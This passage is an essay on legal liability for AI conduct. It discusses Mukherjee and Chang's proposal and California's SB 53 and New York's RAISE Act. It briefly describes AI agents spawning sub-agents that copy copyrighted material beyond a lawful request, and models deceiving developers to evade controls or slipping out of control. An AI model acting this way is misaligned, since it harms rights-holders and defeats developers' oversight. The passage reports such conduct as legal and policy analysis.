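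In Mukherjee and Chang's main hypothetical case, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends. The AI creates several other AIs, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. None of the AIs is a legal person, so the copyright owner can't sue them. The user gave only a general, lawful instruction, and the developer can say that the system has many legitimate uses. Mukherjee and Chang would map how the people and systems influenced one another, and use the three features to work out which human choices led to the copying. They compare this to Roman law, which could hold a slave owner liable for a slave's business dealings even though the slave had no legal standing.

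Mukherjee and Chang's proxies separate foresight from aim, so they could distinguish the incidental AI from the instrumental one, which a purely objective standard could not. Mukherjee and Chang want evidence of goal-directedness for assigning blame to people, though it could also help engineers predict what a system will do next. They don't think the AI is culpable or want to make it a legal person.

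California and New York have written a comparison with human crime into their AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk partly by what a model might do without meaningful human oversight. This includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was more general, covering conduct that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human had committed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

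Neither law says how to judge a model's mental state. Murder and theft both require a particular mental state, so the comparison, taken literally, means asking what the model knew and what it was trying to do. A factory AI that foresaw the deaths might count as a murderer, but an AI with a faulty map might not, because a human in California can be guilty of murder for consciously disregarding a danger to life. A regulator could instead look only at conduct, but the same conduct can be murder or an accident, depending on the person's state of mind.

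The ambiguity matters less than it would in a criminal trial, because these laws are meant mainly to give warning and do not charge the model with anything. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. They can be fined for failing to do either, whether or not anyone at the company meant harm.

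California's list of reportable incidents also goes beyond conduct that resembles a crime. If a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured, the developer must report it regardless of what the model was aiming at. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it. This duty can apply before anyone is hurt, but the developer has to notice the deception first.
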